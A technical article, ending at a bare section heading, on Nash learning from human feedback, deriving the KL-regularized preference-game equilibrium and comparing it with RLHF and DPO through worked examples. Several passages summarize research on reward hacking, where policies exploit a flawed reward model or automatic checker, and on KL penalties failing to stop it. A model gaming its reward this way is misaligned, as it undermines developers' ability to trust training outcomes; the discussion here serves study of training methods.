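# Regularized equilibrium in preference games: what it commits a language model to doing

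## Preference games, the reference model and quantal response equilibrium

A large language model answers a prompt by drawing from a probability distribution over possible texts. After training a model on existing text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. Raters mark which of two answers to a prompt they prefer, and training shifts probability towards the kind of answer they prefer. One family of methods treats this second stage as a game between two players. Each player supplies an answer, and its score is the probability that a rater prefers that answer to the other player's. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the approach its name and most of its notation. The solution they seek has the form of quantal response equilibrium, which economists introduced in 1995 to describe people who choose better options more often but don't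 always choose the best one.

A policy, written π, is the list of probabilities that a model gives each possible answer to a prompt. For a real model the list is far too long to write out, but a prompt with three possible answers is enough to show how the theory works.

### Pairwise preferences

Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer y to answer y′. The two directions of a comparison must add up to one, so P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), and an answer compared with itself scores 1/2. Set out as a square table, these numbers form the preference matrix P. Adding P to its own transpose gives a matrix of ones, and the uniqueness proof below rests on that fact. Munos and colleagues use this example, with the answers relabelled:

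| Probability that raters prefer | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| B | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/11 |
| C | 2/3 | 2/11 | 1/2 |

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), compresses such a table into one score per answer. It normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is y's score minus y′'s. Scores of 0 for A, log 9 for B and log 2 for C reproduce every entry above exactly.

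No such scores exist for many tables. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, no ranking fits. Munos and colleagues show that three raters can produce this pattern even when each one's ranking is consistent. A network that takes both answers as input and returns P(y ≻ y′) can represent the cycle because it doesn't have to give each answer a single score.

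### The game over policies

Let the first player use policy π and the second π′. The probability that a rater prefers the first player's answer is the average of P over both draws:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′), summed over all y and y′.

The second player receives one minus this, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this game has one. Because the players are in identical positions, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the table above, that policy is "always B", since B beats both of the others.

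If training may pick any policy, the game adds nothing to RLHF in this case, because B has the highest score in the table. Munos and colleagues restrict the choice to policies that give A exactly twice the probability of B. Maximizing the expected score then leads to A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, for an average score of 0.73, against 0.69 for always answering C. Yet raters comparing C with a draw from that mixture prefer C in 50 cases out of 99. A penalty for moving away from a reference model is a soft restriction of the same kind, so under a penalty, optimizing for scores and optimizing for preferences can produce different policies even when the scores describe the raters perfectly.

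### The reference and the penalty

The reference policy, written μ, is a fixed model, usually the one that existed before preference training. Developers measure departures from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)).

The divergence is zero when the policies coincide and positive otherwise. If the reference μ splits its probability evenly between two answers and the new policy π splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37, using natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on their order. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an answer that μ never gives.

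Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model was trained on comparisons of particular answers, often sampled from the reference model, and it is more accurate on similar answers. Developers may also want to stay close to a model they already know is safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first reason as it applies to RLHF, where a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors (reward hacking).

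Two papers raise doubts about how well the KL penalty prevents reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test in which one language model was trained against another that acted as judge, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When a stronger judge evaluated the results, the policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common defence, but finds that penalizing the size of the training gradient worked better on human-feedback tasks and in mathematics. These experiments used a single learned or automatic reward, so they bear on preference games only by analogy, but they weaken the assumption that a KL term makes a flawed judge safe to optimize against.

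*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a drawback of the KL penalty. In its experiments, an automatic checker accepted both correct answers and some that exploited the checker. In one setting, training without a penalty was already reducing the share of exploits. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 cancelled that reduction and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty held the model to the base model's mix of accepted answers. The penalty helps only when that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

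### Solving the regularized game

With the penalty included, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

The temperature τ is the weight on the penalty. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the first player's payoff so that the two payoffs sum to one. It does not change what the first player should do, since the first player does not control π′.

To find the best reply to a given π′, write q(y) for P(y ≻ π′), the rate at which answer y wins against the opponent. The part of the payoff that the first player controls is

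Σ π(y) q(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)).

Now move a sliver of probability from answer y to answer z. The payoff changes in proportion to the difference between q(z) − τ log(π(z)/μ(z)) and the same expression for y. At the maximum no such move can help, so the expression must take one common value, c, for every answer that the reference can give:

q(y) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) = c.

Solving for π(y) gives μ(y)·exp((q(y) − c)/τ), where c is determined by the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The best reply is therefore the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(q(y)/τ) and then rescaled. Every answer with positive reference probability keeps a positive probability, because the gain per unit of probability added to an answer grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

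At equilibrium each policy is the best reply to the other. The two turn out to be the same policy, π*, which must then be the best reply to itself:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) and Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the condition for the regularized equilibrium in logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. At equilibrium, each answer's logit equals its reference logit plus its win rate divided by the KL weight.

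Since π* stands on both sides, the line is a condition to satisfy and not yet a recipe. Existence follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: the right-hand side turns any policy into another policy, and does so continuously, so some policy must map to itself. For uniqueness, suppose two policies π and ρ both satisfied the condition. Take logarithms of both versions, subtract one from the other, multiply each answer's line by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up. With d for the vector of differences π − ρ, the result is

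KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π) = (1/τ) dᵀPd.

The right-hand side is zero. Replacing P with the average of P and its transpose leaves dᵀPd unchanged. Every entry of that average is 1/2, so dᵀPd equals half the square of the sum of d's entries. That sum is zero because d is the difference between two probability distributions. Both divergences on the left must therefore be zero, so π equals ρ. Munos and colleagues apply the same cancellation to pairs of policies, which also rules out equilibria in which the two players differ.

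The argument holds for any τ above zero. Without the penalty, the equilibrium may not be unique. For example, if raters are indifferent between all answers, every policy is a Nash equilibrium of the unregularized game, but the regularized game has only one equilibrium, the reference policy.

We can apply the formula to the three-answer table, using a reference that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 and setting τ to 0.25. Putting the reference into the right-hand side returns 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23. Putting that back in returns 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22, and further rounds change only the third decimal place. Against the resulting policy, A wins 33% of comparisons, C 47% and B 75%, yet the model still gives A more often than B or C. Substitution converges quickly here, but with a small τ and cyclical preferences it can cycle without converging, which is one reason for purpose-built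 algorithms such as Nash-MD.

Win rates lie between zero and one, which limits how far the equilibrium can move from the reference. No answer's probability can grow or shrink by more than a factor of e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 when τ is 1 and about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) derives the corresponding bound for RLHF with bounded scores. Training of this kind therefore reweights answers the reference already gives. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero however much raters like it, and a very rare one can remain rare.

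### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists arrived at the formula through psychology. People asked which of two lights is brighter seldom err when the difference is large, but come close to guessing when it is small. Psychologists modelled this by having the probability of a choice rise smoothly with the strength of the stimulus. Economists replaced the strength of the stimulus with the expected payoff of the choice.

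In a game, each player's payoffs depend on what the others do, so the smooth choice rule has to hold for everyone at once. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point where each player's choice probabilities respond to expected payoffs calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities.

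Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give an example in which two people each choose between two locations. The first location is worth V minus the probability p that the other person goes there too, and the second is always worth 0.5. If each person chooses each location with probability proportional to its payoff, and correctly expects the other to do the same, then p = (V − p)/(V − p + 0.5). With V = 1 the solution is p = 1/2, and with V = 5/3 it is p = 2/3. A better first location attracts more visitors, though fewer than it would if crowding did not matter.

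The logit version of quantal response equilibrium makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where λ, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. Unlike choosing in proportion to the payoffs themselves, this rule works when payoffs are negative, and adding the same constant to every payoff leaves the probabilities unchanged. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria exist and that, as λ grows without bound, they approach a subset of the game's Nash equilibria.

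With a moderate amount of noise, play can end up far from the Nash equilibrium, because each player reacts to the others' errors and the errors compound. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, cite versions of the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price earns a bonus. In these versions, the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the price range, while the logit equilibrium puts almost all its probability at the top.

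### What a non-uniform reference changes

If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, μ(y) drops out of the formula for π*. The probability of each answer is then proportional to exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ), which is exactly logit QRE with λ = 1/τ. The KL penalty also becomes equivalent to an entropy bonus, because the KL divergence of π from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy of π, which measures how spread out π is. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, define QRE in two-player zero-sum games as the Nash equilibrium with an entropy bonus. They list equilibria with a KL penalty towards a non-uniform policy as related but separate solutions.

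The language-model literature is looser. Horwitz and colleagues and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* call the solution a QRE whatever the reference, and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) traces the idea of regularizing the game back to McKelvey and Palfrey. The looser usage is defensible, at a price. Since μ(y) equals exp(log μ(y)), the formula also reads

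π*(y) ∝ exp((P(y ≻ π*) + τ log μ(y))/τ).

This is an ordinary logit QRE of an altered game that adds a fixed term, τ log μ(y), to each answer's win rate. The term is never positive, so it acts as a penalty, and it is largest for answers the reference model rarely gives. In the three-answer example, the penalty is 0.09 for A and 0.58 for B. The difference of 0.49 outweighs B's advantage of 0.42 in win rate, so A ends up more probable than B. With a uniform reference and the same τ, the probabilities become 0.13 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.20 for C, which is the order in which raters would rank them.

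The drawback is that the characteristic property of QRE, that better actions are chosen more often, holds for the altered payoffs but can fail for raters' actual preferences. The altered payoffs also depend on the temperature, because the bonus contains τ. A developer who changes τ therefore changes both the payoffs and how strongly the model responds to them. As τ grows without limit, the model returns to its reference, including all the reference's habits, whereas an ordinary logit player chooses uniformly at random when λ falls to zero.

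Readers comparing papers need to check the symbols, because the same letter can mean different things. The letter β is the KL weight in Horwitz and colleagues, in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, and in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), the KL weight is 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Munos and colleagues write the weight as τ and use β for the share of the reference that their algorithm mixes into the opponent. Kang writes the weight as 1/η and uses β for the bound on how far probabilities can move. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses λ for the KL weight, whereas economists use λ for its inverse. In Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper, μ is the error rate and π is a payoff.

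### Mistakes, hidden payoffs and costly departures

Several quite different accounts of how people choose lead to the same logit formula. In one, people misperceive payoffs as they misjudge the brightness of lights, and errors that lose more payoff are rarer. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, place the error in execution instead. Carrying out an intended choice exactly takes effort, and a chooser who weighs that effort against the payoff chooses with logit probabilities.

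Logit choices can also arise without mistakes. A commuter who takes the slower train may know something about the seats that the economist does not. Suppose each option carries an extra payoff that only the chooser sees, and these extras are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Then, to an outsider, the choices of perfect maximizers follow the logit formula. Goeree and colleagues note in their 2018 primer that economists more commonly attribute the noise to such unobserved factors than to bounded rationality.

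The remaining explanation is that choices start from a default. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) models a decision-maker who trades expected utility against the cost of processing information, measured by relative entropy (KL divergence). In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2011) study a chooser who incurs an information cost to learn what the options are worth. Their solution multiplies the logit term for each option by the probability of choosing it before learning anything, so an option that looks attractive in advance is more likely to be chosen, just as a common answer is under μ. However, their initial probabilities are part of the chooser's optimal plan, whereas a reference model is given, and nothing ensures that its probabilities are a sensible starting point.

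A trained model fits the description of a player who is penalized for departing from a default almost by construction, because the developer wrote that penalty into the training objective and chose its size. The penalty applies only during training, but the deployed model's probabilities still reflect it.

Mistakes are a poor explanation for the model in the example giving answer A 44% of the time, because a perfect optimizer of the same objective would do the same. Better training would bring an imperfect model closer to that figure. Real training does leave errors, because a network only approximates the ideal policy, but τ does not measure them.

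Hidden payoffs can describe the model's choices mathematically, since a computer can draw an answer from π* by adding extreme-value noise to each log-probability and taking the largest total. But the "private payoff" is then the output of a random-number generator, and it would be odd to call it a taste. Raters do have tastes that no developer observes, but their disagreements enter through P, before τ plays any part. A λ estimated from a person's choices therefore summarizes something unknown about that person, while 1/τ in a model at regularized equilibrium is a setting that the developer already knows.

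### What the solution commits a model to

In plain RLHF, the same kind of penalty gives a probability proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), where the score r(y) does not depend on what the model does. In the preference game, an answer's score is its win rate against the model's own distribution of answers, so a change in how often the model gives C can alter the relative scores of A and B. The equilibrium therefore commits a model to a whole distribution over answers, with each answer weighted by its reference probability and its win rate against that same distribution.

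The commitment is about probabilities, so it implies little about any single reply. It also no longer holds if someone deploys the model differently from how it was trained. Kang distinguishes recovering the full randomized policy, which deliberately keeps some probability on lower-scoring answers, from identifying the best answer. A system that always returns its top-scoring answer needs only to identify that answer, and its users never see replies sampled from the distribution that the penalty shaped.

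The equilibrium condition also fixes how well π* must do against rivals. No policy can gain an advantage over it once the penalties count, and for any rival π this means

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*, μ) − τ KL(π, μ).

The last term is zero when the rival is the reference itself, so the trained policy always wins at least half the time against it, and the guaranteed margin grows with the distance the policy has moved. In the three-answer example, the guaranteed win rate is 56% and the actual rate is 60%. The guarantee weakens against rivals far from the reference, and it can disappear. For example, the reference gives B only one time in ten, so "always B" is far enough from it that the inequality rules nothing out, and raters prefer B to the equilibrium policy's answer in 75% of comparisons.

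## Two answers and a known majority

When a prompt has two possible answers, the equilibrium can be written in one line. Suppose a user asks for an event's date, which historians dispute. Answer 1 explains the dispute, and answer 2 names a single year. A share p of raters prefers answer 1, and the developer knows p. The solution depends only on p, so it is the same whether the other raters hold a different view or chose carelessly.

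If p = 0.8, answer 1 wins 80% of comparisons against an opponent who always gives answer 2, while answer 2 wins 50% because it is compared with itself. Against an opponent who always gives answer 1, the win rates are 50% and 20%. Both rates change by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.3. If the opponent mixes the two answers, each win rate is a weighted average of its values in these two cases, so the gap is still 0.3. For any p, the gap is p − 1/2.

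At equilibrium, q(y) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) has the same value for both answers. Write π1 and μ1 for the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference give answer 1, and π2 and μ2 for answer 2. Subtracting one answer's equation from the other's gives

log(π1/π2) = log(μ1/μ2) + (p − 1/2)/τ.

The trained policy's log-odds are the reference policy's log-odds plus a shift that does not depend on the opponent's policy. Training methods that differ only in their choice of opponent therefore agree in this game. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the win rate against a fixed opponent under the same KL penalty. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*,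 replaced the fixed opponent with the current policy and proved that the solution is the regularized equilibrium. Both methods produce the log-odds above when there are two answers, and they can differ only with three or more.

### A popular answer that the model rarely gives

Now let the reference explain the dispute only once in a hundred replies, so μ1 = 0.01 and the reference odds are 1 to 99. Four raters in five still prefer that answer. The temperature decides what the trained model does:

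| τ | Odds of answer 1 multiplied by | Probability of answer 1 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35% | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 0.03 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

Answer 1 overtakes answer 2 when the shift cancels the reference's log-odds, which happens at

τ = (p − 1/2)/log(μ2/μ1) = 0.3/log 99 ≈ 0.065.

Above that temperature, the model usually gives the answer that four raters in five reject. The change is fairly abrupt, with the probability of answer 1 rising from 10% at τ = 0.125 to 90% at τ = 0.044. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the answer's rarity, so if the reference gave answer 1 once in 10,000 replies instead of once in 100, the threshold would fall by only about half, to 0.033.

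The 80% at τ = 0.05 matches the raters' split only by coincidence, so it doesn't show that the model learned that split. The figure depends on the reference. If the reference had given answer 1 half the time, the same temperature would have produced 99.8%.

If raters are evenly divided, the shift is zero, so a model that favored one answer 99 to 1 before training still does afterward at every temperature, even though no majority of raters preferred that answer.

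The penalty leaves some probability on every answer that the reference can give, so *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it prevents mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing one answer. This is true only in a technical sense, because the probability can be too small for users ever to see the answer. At τ = 0.008, with p still at 0.8, answer 2 falls from 99% to about 5 in 10^15.

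### The cap on changes in odds

Since p cannot exceed 1, the shift cannot exceed 1/(2τ). Training in this game can therefore multiply the odds between the two answers by at most e^(1/(2τ)), which is 1.65 at τ = 1 and 148 at τ = 0.1. Even if raters unanimously prefer it, an answer that starts at 1% probability cannot become the more likely one unless τ is below 0.109.

With more than two answers, the gap between two win rates can approach 1, so the cap rises to the general limit of e^(1/τ). This doubles the largest possible shift in log-odds between two answers. Suppose the model nearly always gives answer C, and every rater prefers A to C and C to B. A then wins almost every comparison and B almost none, though both may be so rare that C remains the usual reply.

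Enlarging an already large majority has little effect on the shift. Moving from a 90% majority to a 99.9% majority raises it only from 0.4/τ to 0.499/τ. If almost everyone recognizes the minority answer as a dangerous instruction, the shift against it is only about a quarter larger than with a 90% majority. A developer can lower τ to compensate, but that also strengthens the response to every narrow majority. The developer can also get past the cap on the shift by replacing the reference with the partly trained policy, since each new round can multiply the odds again.

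### Long texts

A language model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the token probabilities. Its log-probability is therefore the sum of the token log-probabilities, which grows in magnitude with length. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, define perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If two texts of 100 tokens have perplexities of 3 and 4 under the reference, their log-probabilities differ by 100 × log(4/3), or about 29. At 500 tokens the difference is about 144.

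If 80% of raters prefer the less likely text, it overtakes the other only if τ is below 0.010 at 100 tokens or below 0.002 at 500. Unanimity would raise those limits only to 0.017 and 0.0035. The limits fall with length because the reference model's penalty on a particular wording adds up over the tokens, while the reward for winning a comparison does not depend on the answer's length.

However, developers seldom care about particular wordings. Thousands of texts explain that historians dispute the date, and raters may consider them equally good. If all the texts of one kind have the same win rate, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the two-answer formula applies to the total probability of each kind. A single explanation might have a reference probability of 10^−50 while explanations as a group have 1%. In that case, 1% goes into the formula, and the threshold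 is again 0.065.

Length does matter when raters prefer a change that must be sustained throughout the answer. Suppose they want a plain style, and the reference keeps to it at each token with probability 0.9, independently of the other tokens. The reference then produces a 50-token answer entirely in that style about once in 200 attempts, and an 80% majority can put the style in the lead at temperatures up to 0.057. For a 1,000-token answer, the reference probability is about 10^−46, and the threshold drops to 0.003. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which concerns the training of reasoning models, proves a related result: if a policy departs systematically from its reference at a fixed fraction of positions, its KL divergence from the reference grows at least in proportion to the text's length. So at the same τ, an equally large majority may be able to change an answer's opening sentence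 but not the style of a long essay.

No finite shift can give a positive probability to an answer whose reference probability is zero, and training directly on comparisons doesn't remove this difficulty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on rated pairs without building a separate reward model, treats τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) as the answer's implied score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this score is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small, and cites this as a reason for methods that use several reference models or none. Very small probabilities are the usual case, because an ordinary language model gives every token some probability and exact zeros arise mainly when a developer blocks certain tokens.

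### The same majority with a reward model

In RLHF, a score takes the place of the win rate. The Bradley–Terry model fits any two-answer game with p strictly between 0 and 1, and the difference in scores must equal log(p/(1 − p)) to reproduce the majority. With the same reference and penalty, the solution becomes

log(π1/π2) = log(μ1/μ2) + log(p/(1 − p))/τ.

DPO has the same ideal solution. The shift now grows without limit as p approaches 1. The comparison below keeps the 1% reference answer:

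| Share preferring answer 1 | Shift in the game, times τ | Shift with scores, times τ | Answer 1 leads in the game if τ is below | Answer 1 leads with scores if τ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 1.39 | 0.065 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 4.60 | 0.107 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.50 | no limit | 0.109 | any value |

Raising the majority from 80% to 99% makes the shift in log-odds 1.6 times as large in the game and 3.3 times as large in reward-based training. At τ = 0.1, the game multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 20 when the majority is 80% and by 134 when it is 99%. Reward-based training multiplies them by about a million and by 9 × 10^19, respectively.

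Even for narrow majorities, the reward-based shift is about four times the game's shift at the same τ, because log(p/(1 − p)) is close to 4(p − 1/2) when p is near one half. A reward-based run at τ = 0.04 then behaves like a game at τ = 0.01. Calandriello and colleagues use the two-answer game to prove that a version of DPO trained on the model's own current answers has the same solution as the preference game only when raters are evenly split. The solutions otherwise differ because the two shifts are equal only at zero, as the table shows.

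Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard the unlimited shift as a defect. If every rater prefers answer 1, the score difference is infinite and answer 2 gets zero probability at any τ, so the penalty has no effect when the data look most certain. They add that small samples often look certain by chance. When the true share is 0.8, three independent comparisons have a 51% chance of all favouring answer 1, and a policy fitted exactly to those three would never give answer 2 again. The game also overreacts to such a sample, but its shift is bounded. At τ = 0.1, mistaking 80% for 100% raises an answer that starts at 1% to 60% instead of 17%.

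Real reward models are less extreme than this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that a trained reward network usually underfits comparisons that look certain and returns finite scores, which restores some of the penalty's effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward network. In Kang's bound for RLHF, scores no larger than B in size can change the odds by a factor of at most e^(2B/τ). If B is 2.3, the largest majority the scores can express is 99%. Practical RLHF therefore also has a cap, which depends on how the reward model was built and trained, whereas the game has a cap because a win rate is a probability.

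With an even reference and τ = 1, reward-based training gives answer 1 a probability of exactly p, so the model's replies divide as the raters do. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, aim for this match and show that an uneven reference prevents it even when the reward model represents raters perfectly. They replace the penalty for departing from the reference with a bonus for spreading probability out. In tests, this reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. In the preference game, no single temperature matches raters' shares for every majority. With an even reference, the game needs τ = 0.22 to match an 80% majority and τ = 0.11 to match a 99% majority.

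### Temperatures in published training runs

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text. For their preference-game methods, they tried values of τ between 0.005 and 0.02 and chose 0.008. For the reward-based baseline, they tried 0.01 to 0.2 and chose 0.05. In the preference game at τ = 0.008, an 80% majority multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2 × 10^16, and a unanimous preference multiplies them by the maximum, about 10^27. An answer that starts with a 1% probability becomes the more likely of the two once 53.7% of raters prefer it. With the reward-based method at τ = 0.05, it needs 55.7%.

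So the two settings respond to ordinary majorities in much the same way, although one τ is six times the other. The game at 0.008 produces the larger shift for majorities up to about 94%, and the reward-based method does above that. In both, the reference has little effect on a choice between two short answers, but in the game a log-probability gap of 144 between two long texts would still outweigh any majority.

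These figures describe the exact solution, which training may not reach. Calandriello and colleagues trained on the same kind of task for up to 30,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and two sampled answers per prompt, or up to 1.92 million answers in total. In the exact solution with τ = 0.008, an answer with a reference probability of 10^−12 and 80% support would become nearly certain. But a training run of that size would almost certainly never sample that answer, so it would never compare it with another. The model could learn to give it only by generalizing from similar answers.

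Their best settings also show that a quoted τ means little outside its own method. Across six methods, the best values ranged from 0.008 for the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD to 10 for sequence likelihood calibration. The best value was 1 for online IPO, whose exact solution is the regularized equilibrium. According to the formula, a policy with τ = 1 should barely differ from its reference, since no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e. In the experiments by Munos and colleagues, the reference won only 1% of comparisons with the reward-based baseline, so a policy at the τ = 1 equilibrium could win at most 2.7% against a baseline that strong. Calandriello and colleagues selected their baseline by the same procedure, yet online IPO beat it 79% of the time. Either the code scaled the penalty differently from the written formula, for instance by averaging over tokens,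 or training ended far from the formula's solution.

Win rates also set a lower limit on how far a policy has moved from the reference. The self-play policy trained by Munos and colleagues beat the reference 98.3% of the time, as judged by the language model PaLM 2. A policy gains most per unit of KL divergence when raters agree on a complete ranking of the answers, and even then that win rate requires a divergence of about 3. At the exact equilibrium, τ times the divergence cannot exceed the policy's win rate against the reference minus one half, so at τ = 0.008 the divergence is at most 62.5. The range from 3 to 62.5 is wide, but its lower end is close to the 4.6 needed to turn a 1% answer into a near certainty in the example above.

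The more recent KL weights come from reward-based training. At 0.1, the largest weight in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, one extra point from the judge multiplies an answer's odds by 22,000. That may be why even the strongest penalty made little difference to reward hacking, though this explanation depends on the judge's scale.

If an accepted answer earns one point and a rejected answer none, the weight of 0.3 in *Wrong the Same Way* multiplies the odds of the accepted answer against the rejected one by 28. Two accepted answers earn the same score, so their relative odds don't change, which is why the base model's mix persisted in that experiment. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identifies equal rewards and weak regularization as common conditions under which the training target itself tends to be concentrated.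 A reference that strongly favours one of two equally rewarded answers is already concentrated, and lowering τ does not correct this.

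## Three or more answers: cycles, majority winners and duplicates

With a third answer, win rates depend on what the opponent does, and raters as a group may have no favourite. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three types of rater. With the answers relabelled, type 1 always prefers A to B, type 2 B to C, and type 3 C to A. Each type splits evenly on the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, the raters together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one.

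Without a penalty, each answer in such a cycle must win exactly half its comparisons against the Nash equilibrium mixture. Otherwise a player could gain by giving the best answer more often. Define one answer's margin over another as the share of raters who prefer it, minus one half. What A gains over B must offset what it loses to C, so the ratio of B's probability to C's equals the ratio of C's margin over A to A's margin over B. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

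When the types have equal shares, each answer gets 1/3. If type 1's share falls to 1/3 − ε and the other types' shares rise to 1/3 + ε/2 each, A's margin over B shrinks. C then gets 1/3 − ε, while A and B get 1/3 + ε/2 each.

Munos and colleagues think this mixture reflects the diversity of raters better than the RLHF solution, which gives only B when ε is slightly above zero and only A when it is slightly below. RLHF makes that jump only without a KL penalty; with one, it stays close to its reference when the scores are nearly equal. The mixture also matches the raters poorly. At ε = 0.1, type 1 is the only type that favours A and makes up 23% of raters, but A gets 38% of the mixture. Type 3 makes up 38% of raters and favours C, which gets 23%.

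The same thing happens when every rater has a complete ranking. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes raters with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If their shares are 45%, 30% and 25%, the margins are 0.20 for A over B, 0.25 for B over C and 0.05 for C over A. The equilibrium is 50% A, 10% B and 40% C, although more raters put B first than C.

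Pásztor and colleagues consider the randomness undesirable where users need consistent answers. In their alternative, one policy answers first and another sees that answer before replying. Without penalties, this game has a solution in which the first policy always gives the answer that does best in its worst comparison. In the example, that answer is A, whose worst result is a 55 to 45 loss to C.

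### A cycle with a lopsided reference

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 90 to 10. Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of 1/3. Now suppose the reference gives A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each. Against a policy π, A's win rate is 0.5 + 0.4(π(B) − π(C)), B's is 0.5 + 0.4(π(C) − π(A)) and C's is 0.5 + 0.4(π(A) − π(B)). At τ = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium gives A a probability of 0.416, B 0.158 and C 0.426.

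C comes first, although the reference gave A eight times as often and the raters' preferences treat the three answers symmetrically. The penalty keeps A common, and C is the answer that beats A. Other temperatures give:

| τ | A | B | C | Win rate of C against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
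| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

C overtakes A at a τ of about 0.106, where each has a probability of 42.5%, and stays ahead at every lower temperature. B's probability first drops below its reference value because A is common and beats B, then recovers only as A becomes rarer.

At low temperatures, the reference's extra weight on A raises the probability of C and hardly changes that of A. When the three probabilities are nearly equal, the equilibrium condition requires the sum of win rate and τ log μ to be nearly the same for every answer. A's reference term is τ log 8 higher than the others', so its win rate must be τ log 8 lower. A's win rate falls only if C, which beats it, becomes more common relative to B, which it beats. To a first approximation, the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/3 − 1.73τ for B and 1/3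 + 1.73τ for C. A developer who compared the trained model with an even split would wrongly conclude that the reference had given C extra weight.

### How much raters can prefer another answer

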